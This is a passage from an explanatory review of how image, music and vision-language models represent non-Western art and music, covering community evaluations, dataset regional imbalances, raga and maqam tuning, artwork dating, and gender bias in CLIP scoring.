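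A restricted archive also needs someone to decide who may use it. The Iranian state, a museum abroad and the families in the photographs could all claim that right and would probably decide differently. If the data must not leave the archive, the artist needs a model that runs on a local computer. The best open model in *MULTITEXTEDIT* scored 3.86 for text accuracy, compared with 4.69 for Nano Banana 2, so an artist who keeps the archive private may have to accept worse lettering.

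A participant in Kiden and colleagues' workshops suggested that generators should decline to depict small communities that don't want their information used. This would stop outsiders from generating some of the images they could still make if a community closed its archive. However, it could also block members of the community who want to depict themselves, and users might see it as censorship, as many could reasonably have done when DALL·E 3 refused most political prompts about mainland China.

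The open library and the closed archive can hold different material. The library could include carpet patterns that museums published long ago, while families decide who may use their photographs. That would settle some cases, but the institutions that the historian distrusts could still use the open library. Global Voices' *On centring the human* (2026) supports reclaiming technology and data that others have extracted from people for centuries, but recalls an art critic who asked whether such work might "risk redeeming the context" that produced the technology. A well-run community library could also do this by making generators look more acceptable.

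### Six participants and a developer

Six people are enough to show that a problem exists or that an objection is worth answering, but too few to show how often generators fail or whether most curators of Iranian art would connect garbled text with Orientalist painting. The disagreement about data is informative because it arose even in such a small group of like-minded professionals, but it doesn't indicate which side most Iranian artists would take.

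The way Qadri and colleagues recruited participants further limits how widely the results apply. They used professional networks and required the artists to have some experience with digital tools, so artists who reject such tools were unlikely to take part. The experts worked at American universities and British museums. Some participants became co-authors, which gave them a say in how the paper presents their views but makes the paper less independent. The paper follows two discussions chosen to show the method's value, and readers can't tell how many others were less productive.

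Google employees ran the workshops, and the company has an interest in the conclusion that better tools can solve the problem. This interest probably affected the questions more than the answers. *AI and Non-Western Art Worlds* reports that local art worlds can adapt the tools to their own needs, develop "hacks" for them and imagine other directions for the technology. This list is fairly hopeful, and artists unwilling to take part might have written a different one. However, the authors published an argument for withholding data from companies like their employer, which is hard to explain as promotion. Mirowski and Qadri state that their article gives personal opinions and not Google policy, so it doesn't commit the company to anything.

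### Larger groups and "thick" evaluation

Qadri had previously worked on *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), a community study that examined image generators in South Asia with evaluators from the cultures in the pictures. Those generators have since been replaced, but later researchers have built on the study's approach, usually known as community-based evaluation. In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025), Qadri, Díaz and colleagues argue that such studies identified failures without examining what people mean by good representation.

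The word "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink is that someone closed one eye, while a thick description is that they were signaling to a friend, or parodying such a signal. A thin evaluation of a picture covers whether an object is present and correctly drawn, while a thick one covers what the picture means to the people it shows.

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues worked with 37 people, 15 from India and 11 each from Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Participants wrote prompts from their own experience, such as one for Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. They first commented on the pictures on their own, then discussed them together in four-hour workshops. The researchers deliberately left "good" and "representation" undefined. They found that people judged the pictures on many fine-grained scales, not only accuracy, and that these judgements depended on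 social context and discussion with others. Categories that researchers bring, such as skin tone, may matter less in some cultures than in others.

Thick evaluation is meant to supplement thin evaluation, not replace it, and the carpets show why both are useful. Anyone who reads Persian could have found the gibberish with a thin test, but it took a historian's knowledge to explain why gibberish is worse on a carpet than on a shop sign.

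Kiden and colleagues combined scores with discussion on a larger scale, involving 59 people from 19 countries. They first planned a standard benchmark, but workshop participants, especially those with expertise in cultural studies, warned against a universal test. They then used Gemini to make three pictures for each of 13 prompts in eight countries, 312 in all. Members of the research team judged the pictures of their own countries, together with 16 outside evaluators, two or three for each country.

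The evaluators saw stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and found about half of those demeaning, but the national groups differed widely. Swiss evaluators found every picture of Switzerland stereotypical and none demeaning, because the pictures matched an idealised image that the country uses to attract tourists. Ugandan evaluators found 60% of the pictures of Uganda demeaning. The pictures repeatedly showed rural poverty, even for the capital, and one evaluator thought they would put tourists off.

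People from the same country often disagreed as well. Kiden and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average was 0.53 for Pakistan, 0.01 for South Korea and −0.06 for Nigeria. With three or four people in a group, one unusual evaluator can change these figures a lot, but some of the disagreements have plausible explanations. The only Swiss German evaluator noticed that a picture of a Swiss person showed Bavarian lederhosen, which the French-speaking Swiss evaluators did not notice. In the Nigerian group, two men saw nothing demeaning in a picture that offended the only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria.

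The experts in the Persian Gulf study all worked abroad, which may have affected what they noticed. A curator in Britain may be especially alert to Orientalist painting, while an artist in Tehran might worry more that a slogan could lead to an arrest. Adding participants would help only if they came from different places and generations.

Discussions like these take hours and developers release new models every few months, so some researchers automate the judging of images. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, blind and low-vision people in Britain and residents of two Indian states helped define what a good picture of objects such as a guide cane or a snake boat should show. The researchers then explored having a vision-language model apply these criteria to new pictures. A similar rubric for the carpets could require a legible slogan,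 but a person who reads Persian would have to check the result because models are still so unreliable on calligraphy.

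## Music generators and the traditions missing from their data

Errors in a generated raga, one of the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music, are harder for an outsider to notice than false writing on a generated carpet, which a Persian speaker can recognize at once. The sitar can sound convincing while the melody breaks the raga's rules. *Noise2Music* (2023), a paper on an early text-to-music model, warns that the model's samples might sound "authentic" to people outside a community, since hearing the nuances takes a trained ear or cultural knowledge.

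Text-to-music models produce audio from a prompt. They learn from recordings with descriptions, much as image generators learn from captioned pictures. One group of researchers has counted how much music from each part of the world is available for this training and tested whether a little extra training can supply what is missing.

### Hours of music by region

For *Missing Melodies*, Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2024) collected about 5,000 papers on music through keyword searches. They kept about 800 from eleven conferences and organisations, and 152 of these introduced a dataset. They recorded each dataset's hours of music, genres and regions. For datasets with more than 10,000 hours, they took tags from each file's metadata and mapped them to twelve genres and nine regions. They excluded 7.9% of the datasets because the genre or region was missing, rather than guess.

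The table shows their regional totals. For comparison, it gives each region's share of the songs they found in MusicBrainz, a volunteer-edited music database, and its share of the population, based on the figures they used.

| Region of the music | Hours | Share of hours | Share of MusicBrainz songs | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 6,128 | 53.4% | 28.5% | 10% |
| East Asia | 2,818 | 24.5% | 1.3% | 22% |
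| America, except Latin America | 922 | 8.0% | 57.0% | 8% |
| South Asia | 589 | 5.1% | 1.3% | 27% |
| Middle East | 570 | 5.0% | 2.7% | 6% |
| Latin America | 333 | 2.9% | 4.5% | 9% |
| Central Asia | 57 | 0.5% | 1.9% | 1% |
| Oceania | 42 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1% |
| Africa | 28 | 0.2% | 1.9% | 16% |

Mehta and colleagues count the first three regions, which have 86% of the hours, as the Global North and the other six as the Global South. This grouping puts China in the North and Australia in the South. Moving East Asia to the South would raise the South's share from 14% to 39%.

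A bigger problem is that the regional totals add up to only about 11,500 hours, and the genre totals to 1.1 million. Nearly all the recordings apparently had a genre label but no usable region, so the 86% figure is based on about 1% of the music. If the rest is mostly Western pop and rock, the Global South's true share is far below 14%. *Music for All* (2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, puts non-Western genres at 5.7% of dataset hours, though it uses different categories.

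Whether a region is under-represented also depends on what its share of the data is compared with. South Asia's share of the hours is far below its share of the population but about four times its share of the songs in MusicBrainz. The Global South as a whole has 14% of the hours and 13% of the MusicBrainz songs, so it has no shortfall by that measure. But MusicBrainz volunteers may have catalogued little South Asian music, in which case a dataset that matched MusicBrainz would repeat the gap. Africa is under-represented by either measure. Its 50 most-viewed songs had nearly twice as many YouTube views as Europe's, yet the datasets hold over 200 times as much European music as African music.

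Europe leads partly because researchers often use its classical music, much of which is free of copyright. American pop, rock and country receive less attention. American music makes up 57% of the songs in MusicBrainz but only 8% of the hours in research datasets. Those hours partly reflect what researchers could legally share, so the low figure doesn't show that generators neglect American music.

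The study's main definition of fairness does not account for these differences. Under this definition, a system is fair when the gap between the best- and worst-supplied regions is as small as possible, which would give Oceania as many hours as South Asia, which has about forty times as many people. The definition also assumes that quality rises in proportion to hours. If music follows the logarithmic rule that Udandarao and colleagues found for images, going from 28 to 280 hours of African music would help about as much as going from 6,000 to 60,000 hours of European music. Small collections could then help a lot, although 280 hours would still have to represent the music of a whole continent.

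### What a raga or a maqam consists of

The number of hours of recordings also doesn't show how much of a tradition the data preserves. The ragas Bhupali and Deshkar use the same five notes, so a list of permitted notes can't distinguish them. Bhupali emphasizes the third note of the scale and the lower half of the octave, while Deshkar emphasizes the sixth and the upper half.

*Computational Raga Recognition* (2026) describes another raga, Yaman, by its resting notes, its balance between the two halves of the octave, its characteristic notes, the paths it takes up and down, and its typical phrases. The program compared recordings of Yaman with models of five ragas. The Yaman model scored 84.0%, the related Shuddha Kalyan 64.9% and Marwa 0%. The phrases and paths stayed fairly constant between performances, but the resting notes varied more. The test used only recordings of Yaman, so it doesn't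 show how well the program would recognise other ragas.

Fine pitch matters too. Musicians measure intervals in cents:

interval in cents = 1200 × log₂(higher frequency / lower frequency)

An octave is 1,200 cents, and Western tuning divides it into twelve equal steps of 100. A singer of the raga Yaman may tune the third note to the drone at a ratio of 5:4, which is 386 cents. The nearest Western step is 400, so rounding raises the note by only 14 cents.

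The loss is larger in the maqam (Turkish *makam*) traditions of the Middle East. In the Arabic maqam bayati, the second note is roughly 150 cents above the first. The nearest notes in the twelve-step scale are at 100 and 200 cents, so rounding moves the note by about 50 cents, half the distance between neighbouring piano keys. If the first note is D at 293.7 Hz, the second is at about 320 Hz, between the piano's E flat at 311 Hz and E at 330 Hz.

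*Algebraic Structures in Microtonal Music* (2025) describes dividing the octave into 24 steps, which would provide a note at 150 cents. A finer grid makes the errors smaller but still gives each note one correct pitch, while musicians in different regions tune the same maqam differently. According to *An Open Research Dataset of the 1932 Cairo Congress of Arab Music* (2025), the Turkish musicologist Rauf Yekta rejected the 24-step equal scale and wanted to preserve the traditional system.

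These losses affect models that learn from notation, which 51% of the music-generation papers in *Missing Melodies* used. MIDI, the common digital format, can bend a note away from its step, but a program that reads only the note numbers discards the bend and turns a *meend*, the slow glide between two notes in Hindustani (North Indian) music, into separate steps.

Models that learn from audio receive every pitch and glide in the recording, but they still lose context. *Who Gets Heard?* (Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) traces this loss to how people label music. Datasets have separate labels for minor varieties of electronic music, such as "melodic house", but group whole traditions under "world" or "ethnic". The metadata seldom records where a piece comes from or what occasion it is played for, and most tags are in English.

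Cutting recordings into short clips removes their musical form. A Hindustani performance often opens with a long section without drums, in which the musician gradually introduces the raga. A 30-second clip from this section may contain only three of the raga's notes. If the clip inherits the whole recording's label, the model may also learn to associate a rhythmic cycle with a passage that has no drums.

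### Training adapters on Hindustani and Turkish music

Retraining a large generator takes a lot of computing power, so researchers have tried adapters, small modules that they insert into an existing model. They train only the adapter and leave the rest of the model unchanged. In its simplest form, an adapter changes the list of numbers h that passes between two layers of the network:

new h = h + B · g(A · h)

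A compresses the list, g is a fixed curve and B expands the result to the list's original length. Training adjusts A and B. Because the adapter adds its result to h, the model keeps most of its earlier abilities.

*Music for All* tried adapters on two open generators, with mixed results. Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (2025) then compared adapter designs in *Exploring Adapter Design Tradeoffs for Low Resource Music Generation*. One generator was Meta's MusicGen, which builds a recording by predicting one small piece of sound after another. The other, Mustango, uses diffusion, and its developers trained it with chord and beat information as well as text.

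The training recordings came from Dunya, a research collection with detailed metadata. After cutting them into 30-second clips, the researchers had 209 hours of Hindustani music and 157 hours of Turkish makam. Each prompt named the instruments, the raga or makam, and the rhythmic cycle. The Hindustani recordings covered 200 ragas, or only about an hour each on average.

The adapter's position mattered a great deal. In MusicGen's middle layers, it often reduced the output to static or loud beeps, even for prompts that the original model handled well. In the last layers, it could add ornaments and fine pitch detail without destroying the structure. Adapters with about 40 million adjustable parameters generally worked best. Training one took 20–22 hours of processor time for MusicGen and about 45 for Mustango.

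To score the results automatically, the researchers used Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), which compares the embeddings of generated and real clips. For each set, a program calculates the average embedding μ and a table Σ of how the numbers vary together:

FAD = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The trace is the sum of the numbers on a table's diagonal. Two sets with the same averages and variation have a distance of 0. A music expert and a keen listener also compared clips from the adapted models in a knockout contest.

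| Tradition | Generator and type of adapter | FAD (lower is better) | Listeners' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindustani | MusicGen, convolution | 10.0 | Winner: clear and coherent |
| Hindustani | Mustango, convolution | 6.4 | Good ornaments, but unstable pitch |
| Turkish makam | MusicGen, transformer | 13.0 | Winner: flowing, with good long-range form |
| Turkish makam | Mustango, convolution | 8.4 | Close, but sometimes repetitive |

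A convolution adapter processes mainly neighbouring moments, which suits ornaments. A transformer adapter relates distant moments to each other, which may have helped with the changes of mode in makam. The metric's results conflicted with the listeners' judgements of the generators in both traditions. Mehta and colleagues suggest that Mustango's wider range of instruments and melodies brought its output as a whole closer to the real recordings, while its individual clips had misplaced notes. They think Mustango struggled because it no longer received the chords and beats it had been trained with.

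The contest doesn't show whether the adapters taught the models a raga. The listeners judged clarity, pleasantness and freedom from unwanted noises, so a clip could win in the wrong raga. The contest also left out the unadapted models. It had only two listeners, and a listener's background can change the result. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) played the same clips in three countries. Listeners in Italy and Argentina preferred a fine-tuned model, but those in Japan did not.

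FAD can't settle the question either, because its embeddings come from a network trained on few recordings of Indian instruments. According to *Missing Melodies*, guitars appear in 44% of that network's training clips, sitars in 1.4%, and tablas in 1.5%. *Universal Music Representations?* (2025) tested five newer audio models on six collections of world music and also found a Western bias. In a better test, trained listeners would try to name the raga in unlabelled clips from the original and adapted models.

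In *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (2026), the best language models correctly answered 85–90% of questions about ragas, notation and musical culture, but even the strongest model's compositions were faithful to the style only 40% of the time.

### Commercial generators

The companies behind the most popular generators don't publish their training data. *Semantic and Semiotic Interplays in Text-to-Audio AI* (2025) mentions reports that Suno and Udio used large collections from platforms such as YouTube. If so, counts from research datasets may be a poor guide to how well these generators cover different traditions, and the only way to find out is to test their output.

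The largest such test is by Solak, Grötschla and colleagues (2025), in *Bias beyond Borders*. They chose about 9,300 artists from 79 countries, and a language model wrote a style description and lyrics based on each artist's profile. Four commercial generators turned these into about 73,000 tracks, which the researchers compared with the artists' real recordings. The table gives one of their measures, a distance similar to FAD, for some regions. Lower scores mean the generated music is more like the real music.

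| Region | Mureka v6 | Suno v4 | Udio v1.5 | Riffusion FUZZ 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 15.4 | 10.3 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Latin America | 19.8 | 13.5 | 5.3 | 13.4 |
| Eastern Asia | 17.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 | 20.7 |
| Southern Asia | 23.5 | 21.7 | 6.9 | 15.2 |
| Northern Africa | 23.9 | 21.8 | 10.8 | 12.6 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 22.4 | 19.7 | 8.8 | 19.2 |

All four generators did worse on African and Southern Asian music than on Western European music, as one would expect from the dataset counts. But on this measure, three of the four did better on Latin American music, which makes up 2.9% of the hours, than on East Asian music, which makes up 24.5%. If companies trained on music from YouTube, where Latin pop is hugely popular, that could explain the difference.

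Some of the gap may have other causes. Old or rough recordings differ from a generator's clean sound whatever the style, and the language model may write worse lyrics in languages with little online text. The comparison of genres is more informative. Solak and colleagues found that Suno's ghazals, a form of sung poetry, were closer to real pop than to real ghazals, and its opera was likewise closer to pop than to real opera. Australian pub rock was also among the difficult genres, while K-pop scored about as well as mainstream styles. Western music can therefore also suffer if it is old or local.

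The researchers generated these tracks in 2025, and tests of newer versions rarely cover these traditions. The *Qwen-Music Technical Report* (2026) compares Alibaba's generator with Suno V5.5, and 50 professionals found the two about equally good. All 600 test inputs were in Chinese or English. *SongSong* (2026) tested Suno and the Chinese generator SkyMusic on settings of *ci*, a kind of classical Chinese lyric poetry. Both produced almost nothing but pop, even when given an example. The paper presents a competing generator but reports that Suno and SkyMusic did better when listeners judged the results as ordinary music.

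The most precise recent test concerns the second note of the maqam bayati. In *MazzikaAI*, Du, Abdeljaouad and colleagues (2026) built a system that accompanies a live keyboard player by sending text prompts to Google's Lyria RealTime. They replayed the same performance with a prompt that spelled out the maqam, including its quarter tones, ornaments and resting notes, and with one that described a generic Western scale. When the melody was near the second note, it fell between 125 and 175 cents above the tonic 59% of the time with the maqam prompt and 24% with the Western one.

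Lyria can therefore produce pitches between the piano keys, and it produces more of them when the prompt is detailed and well informed. But the sound as a whole had no clear peak at 150 cents above D. Its energy was spread almost evenly over E flat, E and the note between them, so the melody may often have slid through the right pitch without settling on it. Du and colleagues conclude that prompting alone can't produce a stably tuned note. They made only three runs with each prompt, and one of the three with the detailed prompt failed to establish D as the main note. They also didn't test the name of the maqam alone, which is what most users would type.

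Prompts may have limited power over other generators too. In *MADlibs*, Keating, Schaffer and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 10,000 prompts from each of five methods and found that features such as tempo and instruments depended more on the model than on the prompts. They wanted to include Lyria, but Google's request limits ruled out a large test. Nobody seems to have tested open and commercial generators on the same set of ragas or maqams, so it is uncertain which kind does better.

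*Missing Melodies* recommends that generators warn users about genres they have learned poorly and decline to generate those they haven't learned at all. To do this, a developer would need a reliable way to detect when a generated ghazal isn't really a ghazal, and current audio models are bad at such judgments. *UniVerse* (2026) reports that models which answer questions about music tend to overlook regional modes and small differences in tuning, and rely too heavily on the accompanying text. Such a model might accept a pop song as a ghazal if it were labelled as one.

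## How models date, interpret and value artworks

Vision-language models misread pictures much as audio models misread music. Gaps in their knowledge of art can pass into image generators, because developers use these models to caption training images and judge generated ones. OpenAI, for example, trained DALL·E 3 mostly on captions that a model had written. A model's judgements can also decide which version of a generator a company releases.

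Delacroix's painting of Medea shows how this could happen. In the Greek myth she murders her children, and Delacroix painted her clutching them while holding a dagger. Padó and Thomas (2025), in *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models*, showed the picture without its title to three open models. One model's output was "a tender and intimate moment between a woman and a child". Another's identified the blade but still gave motherly love as the picture's subject. If a developer used such a description as a training caption, an image generator would learn to associate a scene of murder with tenderness.

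The remedy for an error like this depends on its cause. Data may be missing, as when nobody has published anything about a mask, or poor, as when a catalogue record gives the wrong date. A model may also interpret good data using expectations that belong to other works. This third cause seems to explain the Medea error. The dagger is visible and the myth is well documented, but the models gave the picture the meaning that a mother holding her children usually has. Padó and Thomas add that safety training may have discouraged one model from describing violence, though they saw similar mistakes in other works.

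### Dating 6,000 artworks

Dating is useful for studying these causes because an estimated year can be compared with a recorded one. *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision–Language Models* (Schneider and Bell, 2026) used 6,000 works dated from 1401 to 2000 from Wikidata, the open database linked to Wikipedia. Each half-century had 500 works, divided equally among paintings, prints, drawings and sculptures. A model couldn't do well on this set just by guessing the most common period.

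They used five existing image models without retraining them and proceeded in four steps:

1. An image model turned each picture into an embedding, which they shortened to 128 numbers.
2. A program learned from 4,800 works to estimate an early, a middle and a late year from those numbers.
3. With another 600 works, they widened the range between the early and late years until it included the recorded date about 80% of the time.
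4. They tested the result on the last 600 works.

The early and late estimates come from a lopsided penalty. If y is the recorded year and q the estimate, then

penalty = max[τ(y − q), (τ − 1)(y − q)]

where τ is 0.1 for the early year, 0.5 for the middle one and 0.9 for the late one. For a work from 1700 and τ = 0.9, an estimate of 1650 costs 45 points, while 1750 costs only 5. Training therefore pushes the late estimate forward until about nine in ten similar works are older than it.

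CLIP was the most accurate of the five. Its middle estimate was wrong by 65.7 years on average, compared with 143.5 years for a program that ignored the picture. Two models that had learned from images without captions were wrong by 86.5 and 101.7 years, so learning from text seems to help with dating. CLIP's date ranges were 235 years wide on average, the span from 1600 to 1835. Ranges that wide accurately reflect the uncertainty but are of little use to a cataloguer.

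The errors were uneven across the centuries. These are the results for SigLIP2, a newer model about as accurate as CLIP:

| Recorded date | Average error | Average shift | Recorded date within the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1401–1500 | 91 years | 87 years too late | 60% |
| 1501–1600 | 76 years | 67 years too late | 78% |
| 1601–1700 | 56 years | 32 years too late | 91% |
| 1701–1800 | 55 years | 33 years too early | 95% |
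| 1801–1900 | 58 years | 44 years too early | 90% |
| 1901–2000 | 75 years | 69 years too early | 73% |

The date estimates drift towards the middle of the timeline. This is partly because a model trained only on dates after 1400 can hardly place a work from 1420 too early. When a picture offers few clues, guessing a date near the middle also keeps the penalty for error low. The drift is therefore not evidence of cultural bias, but it does show that an "80%" range can be misleading. For 15th-century works, the range included the recorded date only 60% of the time.

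The models dated sculptures least accurately, with an average error of 92 years against 56 for paintings. The dataset had equal numbers of both, so a shortage of sculptures in it doesn't explain the difference. A photograph shows only one side of a sculpture, and the lighting varies from museum to museum. The image models may also have learned from fewer sculptures to begin with. Schneider and Bell say their study design can't separate these explanations.

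### A pulpit design dated 1961

One of the large errors concerns de Coxie's *Design for the Front of a Pulpit*, a drawing that Wikidata dates to 1961. It has a religious subject and ornament associated with a much earlier period. Schneider and Bell conclude that the model dated the drawing's visual language rather than the drawing itself. On that reading, the data were good, but the model erred because it had no way to allow for a modern designer working in an old style. A historian could examine the paper or look for the commission, neither of which appears in a photograph.

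But the drawing's catalogue date of 1961 may be wrong. Coxie, or de Coxie, was the name of a family of Flemish painters who worked from the 16th century to the early 18th, so 1961 could be a slip for 1691. If the model had estimated 1700, for example, it would be 261 years off the catalogue date but only nine years off 1691. The drawing would then be an example of poor catalogue data. Schneider and Bell didn't trace each date to its source, and they warn that Wikidata's dates are not ground truth. Confirming this date would mean checking the record with the drawing's owner.

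A still life by the Flemish painter Frans Snyders has no such problem, since he died in 1657, yet the model dated it more than a century too late. Painters went on making similar still lifes for generations, so the genre is weak evidence of the date. None of the three causes explains this error well. The picture may be hard to date by eye, at least for a program that doesn't recognise Snyders's style.

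### One timeline for every tradition

Schneider and Bell also report that models often seem to place non-Western objects on the timeline of European art. They call this aggregation bias, which arises when one model has to fit groups that follow different patterns. For example, in most of the European pictures in such a dataset, flat figures indicate an early date. A model that has learned this rule could date a hypothetical 18th-century Ethiopian icon with flat figures to the 15th century, even if the icon's photograph and catalogue record were perfect.

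More data would help only if the program could also learn that the rule changes from one tradition to another. Researchers could test this by adding the region of origin as an input. If errors then fell with the same set of works, the frame was at fault, but if they fell only after more Ethiopian works were added, data had been missing. Schneider and Bell couldn't run a systematic analysis because Wikidata often lacks reliable information about the culture and place of non-Western objects, which also makes the wrong frame harder to detect. They instead chose examples by hand to illustrate possible biases, so the examples can't show how common this one is.

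### Signs, meanings and a machine judge

Interpreting a picture is harder than dating it. Padó and Thomas asked their three models eight questions about each of 38 artworks, from what kind of object it was to how it used symbols. The answers got worse as the questions required more interpretation. One model gave the winged figure in Dürer's *Melencolia I* a halo that she doesn't have, perhaps because the engraving resembles religious pictures. The largest model mistook Seurat's *Circus Sideshow* for his more famous *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte* and mixed up the two in its description. A model that has memorised more famous works can therefore make mistakes that a less knowledgeable one would not. The only non-Western work among the 38 was an 18th-century picture of an Indian lady, whose expression the Qwen models interpreted correctly.

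*On Semiotic-Grounded Interpretive Evaluation of Generative Art* (Jiang, 2026) presents a judge for generated pictures that is designed to account for symbols. It draws on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's theory that a sign can refer to something by resemblance, by a factual connection or by convention. A painted flame resembles fire, smoke is connected to fire, and a dove means peace only because people agree that it does. Most automatic scorers reward resemblance, so they tend to miss meanings that depend on convention.

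The judge, SemJudge, compares two pictures made from the same prompt. A vision-language model first divides the prompt into signs and writes down what each one refers to and how a viewer might understand it. It then does the same for both pictures, drawing boxes around figures and objects and treating style as a sign that applies to the whole image. Links between the signs record whether one supports or contrasts with another. Finally, the model chooses the picture that better conveys the prompt's meaning and cites signs as reasons for its choice.

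Jiang tested this with 187 prompts and 935 pictures from 16 generators, using the majority view of 12 experts as the reference. The main measure is Kendall's tau, which is 1 if a judge matches the experts on every pair and 0 if it matches them on half. The last column converts tau into the approximate share of pairs on which the judge matches the experts.

| Judge | Kendall's tau | Pairs on which it agrees with the experts |
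|---|---|---|
| LAION's aesthetic predictor | 0.03 | 52% |
| CLIP | 0.04 | 52% |
| PickScore, trained on people's preferences | 0.20 | 60% |
| SemJudge with a small Qwen model | 0.53 | 77% |
| SemJudge with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.75 | 87% |
| Majority of non-experts | 0.79 | 90% |

CLIP and the aesthetic predictor, which developers have used to filter training images, barely beat chance. SemJudge came close to the non-experts, but the division into signs explains only part of its success. In that test, the same small Qwen model scored 0.48 when it chose directly between the pictures and 0.55 when it used the signs. Asking which picture conveys the meaning better seems to have mattered more than dividing it into signs.

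SemJudge also answered 600 multiple-choice questions about the meaning of pictures. With Gemini, it got 92.4% right, compared with 93.2% for the experts and 81.5% for the non-experts. Language models had drafted and screened the questions, which may have made them easier for a model, although experts also reviewed them.

The prompts draw on Christian, East Asian, Hindu and Islamic traditions as well as modern art. Jiang acknowledges that minority traditions and contemporary conceptual art are poorly covered, because experts and stable agreement were hard to find. The quality checks made this worse, since prompts were revised or dropped if non-experts disagreed too much about them, and reviewers rejected questions that required esoteric knowledge. A question about a Kòmò mask, whose meaning its association deliberately keeps from outsiders, would be very unlikely to pass these checks. The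 87% therefore applies to symbols whose meaning is fairly widely shared.

### The right answer for a shallow reason

Jiang cautions that SemJudge can choose the right picture while relying on cues familiar worldwide and neglecting those specific to a culture. This could happen with one of the prompts, which calls for a parable by the Persian poet Rumi in the style of Ottoman tiles from Iznik. In the parable, a man knocks at his beloved's door, answers "I" when asked who is there, and is turned away. Years later he answers "You" and is let in. The picture must tell the story in two scenes, without text, surrounded by tulips in cobalt, turquoise and red.

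If one picture has the tulips and both scenes and the other has none of these, a judge that recognises only the tulips will still get full credit for picking the first. But it will probably choose wrongly between a picture with beautiful tulips and no parable and a plainer one that shows the parable. Pairs with the familiar symbol in one picture and the less familiar one in the other would reveal this weakness.

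Experts rated SemJudge's explanations closer to their own reasoning than those of the other methods. But people found only 75% of the boxes Gemini drew around its evidence satisfactory, and 53% of those from the small Qwen model. These figures aren't broken down by tradition, so they can't show whether SemJudge's reasons are weaker for Hindu or Islamic subjects than for Christian ones.

### "Masterpieces" by men and women at the Met

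Models can also rank works by importance, for instance when someone searches a museum's collection for "masterpieces". Singh, Bhatia and Joshi (2026), in *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts*, tested whether CLIP gives lower scores to works by women. They collected 1,500 public-domain objects from nine departments of the Met, none of them devoted to African, Islamic or ancient art. They could assign a gender to the named artists of 882 works, 625 by men and 257 by women. Removing works whose images wouldn't load left 534 by men and 209 by women.

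They compared each image with three pairs of descriptions, such as "an important masterpiece of fine art" and "a minor, forgettable work of art". The full list of ten descriptions also had four neutral ones, and CLIP's similarities became probabilities that add up to 1. The score is the average over the three pairs:

score = average of [P(high-value description) − P(low-value description)]

They then used a regression to estimate the gap between men and women for works of the same medium, century and shape. OpenCLIP, in the last column, is a version of CLIP trained on LAION data.

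| | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, men | −0.0035 | 0.0237 |
| Average score, women | −0.0067 | 0.0171 |
| Gap in favour of men | 0.0032 | 0.0066 |
| Gap after the controls | 0.0037 | 0.0065 |
| Variation in scores that all the factors explain | 1.8% | 1.7% |

None of the gaps was statistically significant, and the controls barely changed them. A further test indicated that any difference is smaller than a quarter of the scores' standard deviation, but it couldn't rule out a difference of a fifth. In Singh and colleagues' own results, medium, century, shape and gender together explain less than 2% of the variation in scores, which contradicts their remark that differences in the collection explain it.

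Elsewhere they say more cautiously that the score is too coarse to prove the model fair. It could show no difference between groups simply because it doesn't respond to artistic importance. Comparing the scores of celebrated works with those of works that curators consider minor would test this.

The controls raise the same difficulty as adjusting for Doré's choice of engraving. In the final sample, textiles and decorative works make up 11% of the women's works and 5% of the men's. One of the low-value descriptions is "a decorative craft object", which already ranks craft below art. If a model scored textiles lower, women's scores would fall more than men's, but a comparison within each medium would hide this. The uncontrolled gap was also small here, so using the controls made little difference, though it could matter in another collection.

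### What a name leaves out

The Met's gender field is filled in mainly for women, so Singh and colleagues used a program to infer the rest from first names. In a check of 100 artists against biographical records, the gender was correct for 96, but for only 18 of the 20 from the 15th and 16th centuries. By this method, women made 24% of the 15th-century works with an assigned gender, which is implausibly high given how few women artists of the period are known by name. The program may have misread names such as Andrea, which is a man's name in Italian and a woman's in English.

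The method also removes phrases such as "circle of" before it looks up a name, so a picture from the circle of Artemisia Gentileschi would count as a woman's work even if a man painted it. Works made partly by women may carry the name of the father or husband who ran the workshop. A first name also can't show that an artist lived as neither a man nor a woman.

The largest omission is the 618 works, 41% of the sample, whose makers were anonymous or had names the program couldn't classify. Singh and colleagues point out that museums often recorded women's domestic work without the maker's name, so testing only named artists leaves out many of these women. A better name-reading program couldn't fix this, because the names are missing.

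Poor catalogue data adds to the problem. The unnamed group reportedly contains 236 textiles, but the category that includes textiles and decorative arts has only 115 works in the whole sample. The program assigned the medium by searching for words such as "canvas" and "panel", so it may have classed embroideries on canvas as paintings, which would make the control for medium unreliable too.

### African art in language models

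African art is nearly absent from the studies of dating and valuation, and there is little research on how language models describe it. Bignotti (2025), in *Potential bias in AI*, argues that models trained mostly on Western sources treat African art as separate from the history of art and describe it in generic terms. Bignotti also distinguishes a shortage of data from data that fail to convey the richness of a tradition.

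In a mostly theoretical paper, Bignotti tried out an existing measure, the Bias Intelligence Quotient, on a few questions about African art, its relationship to Western art and colonialism. The measure combines ratings of an answer's bias, tone and sensitivity to context with a fixed value for the diversity of the system's training data. That value is 0.2 for ChatGPT and 0.3 for Latimer AI, a system designed to include more Black history and culture. Identical answers from two systems could therefore get different scores, which makes the measure a poor way to find out whether training data affect the answers.

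The paper reports no scores for its test and says the results can't be generalised. Its findings are best read as a hypothesis about language models, which is plausible given how Midjourney captioned photographs of colonised people.

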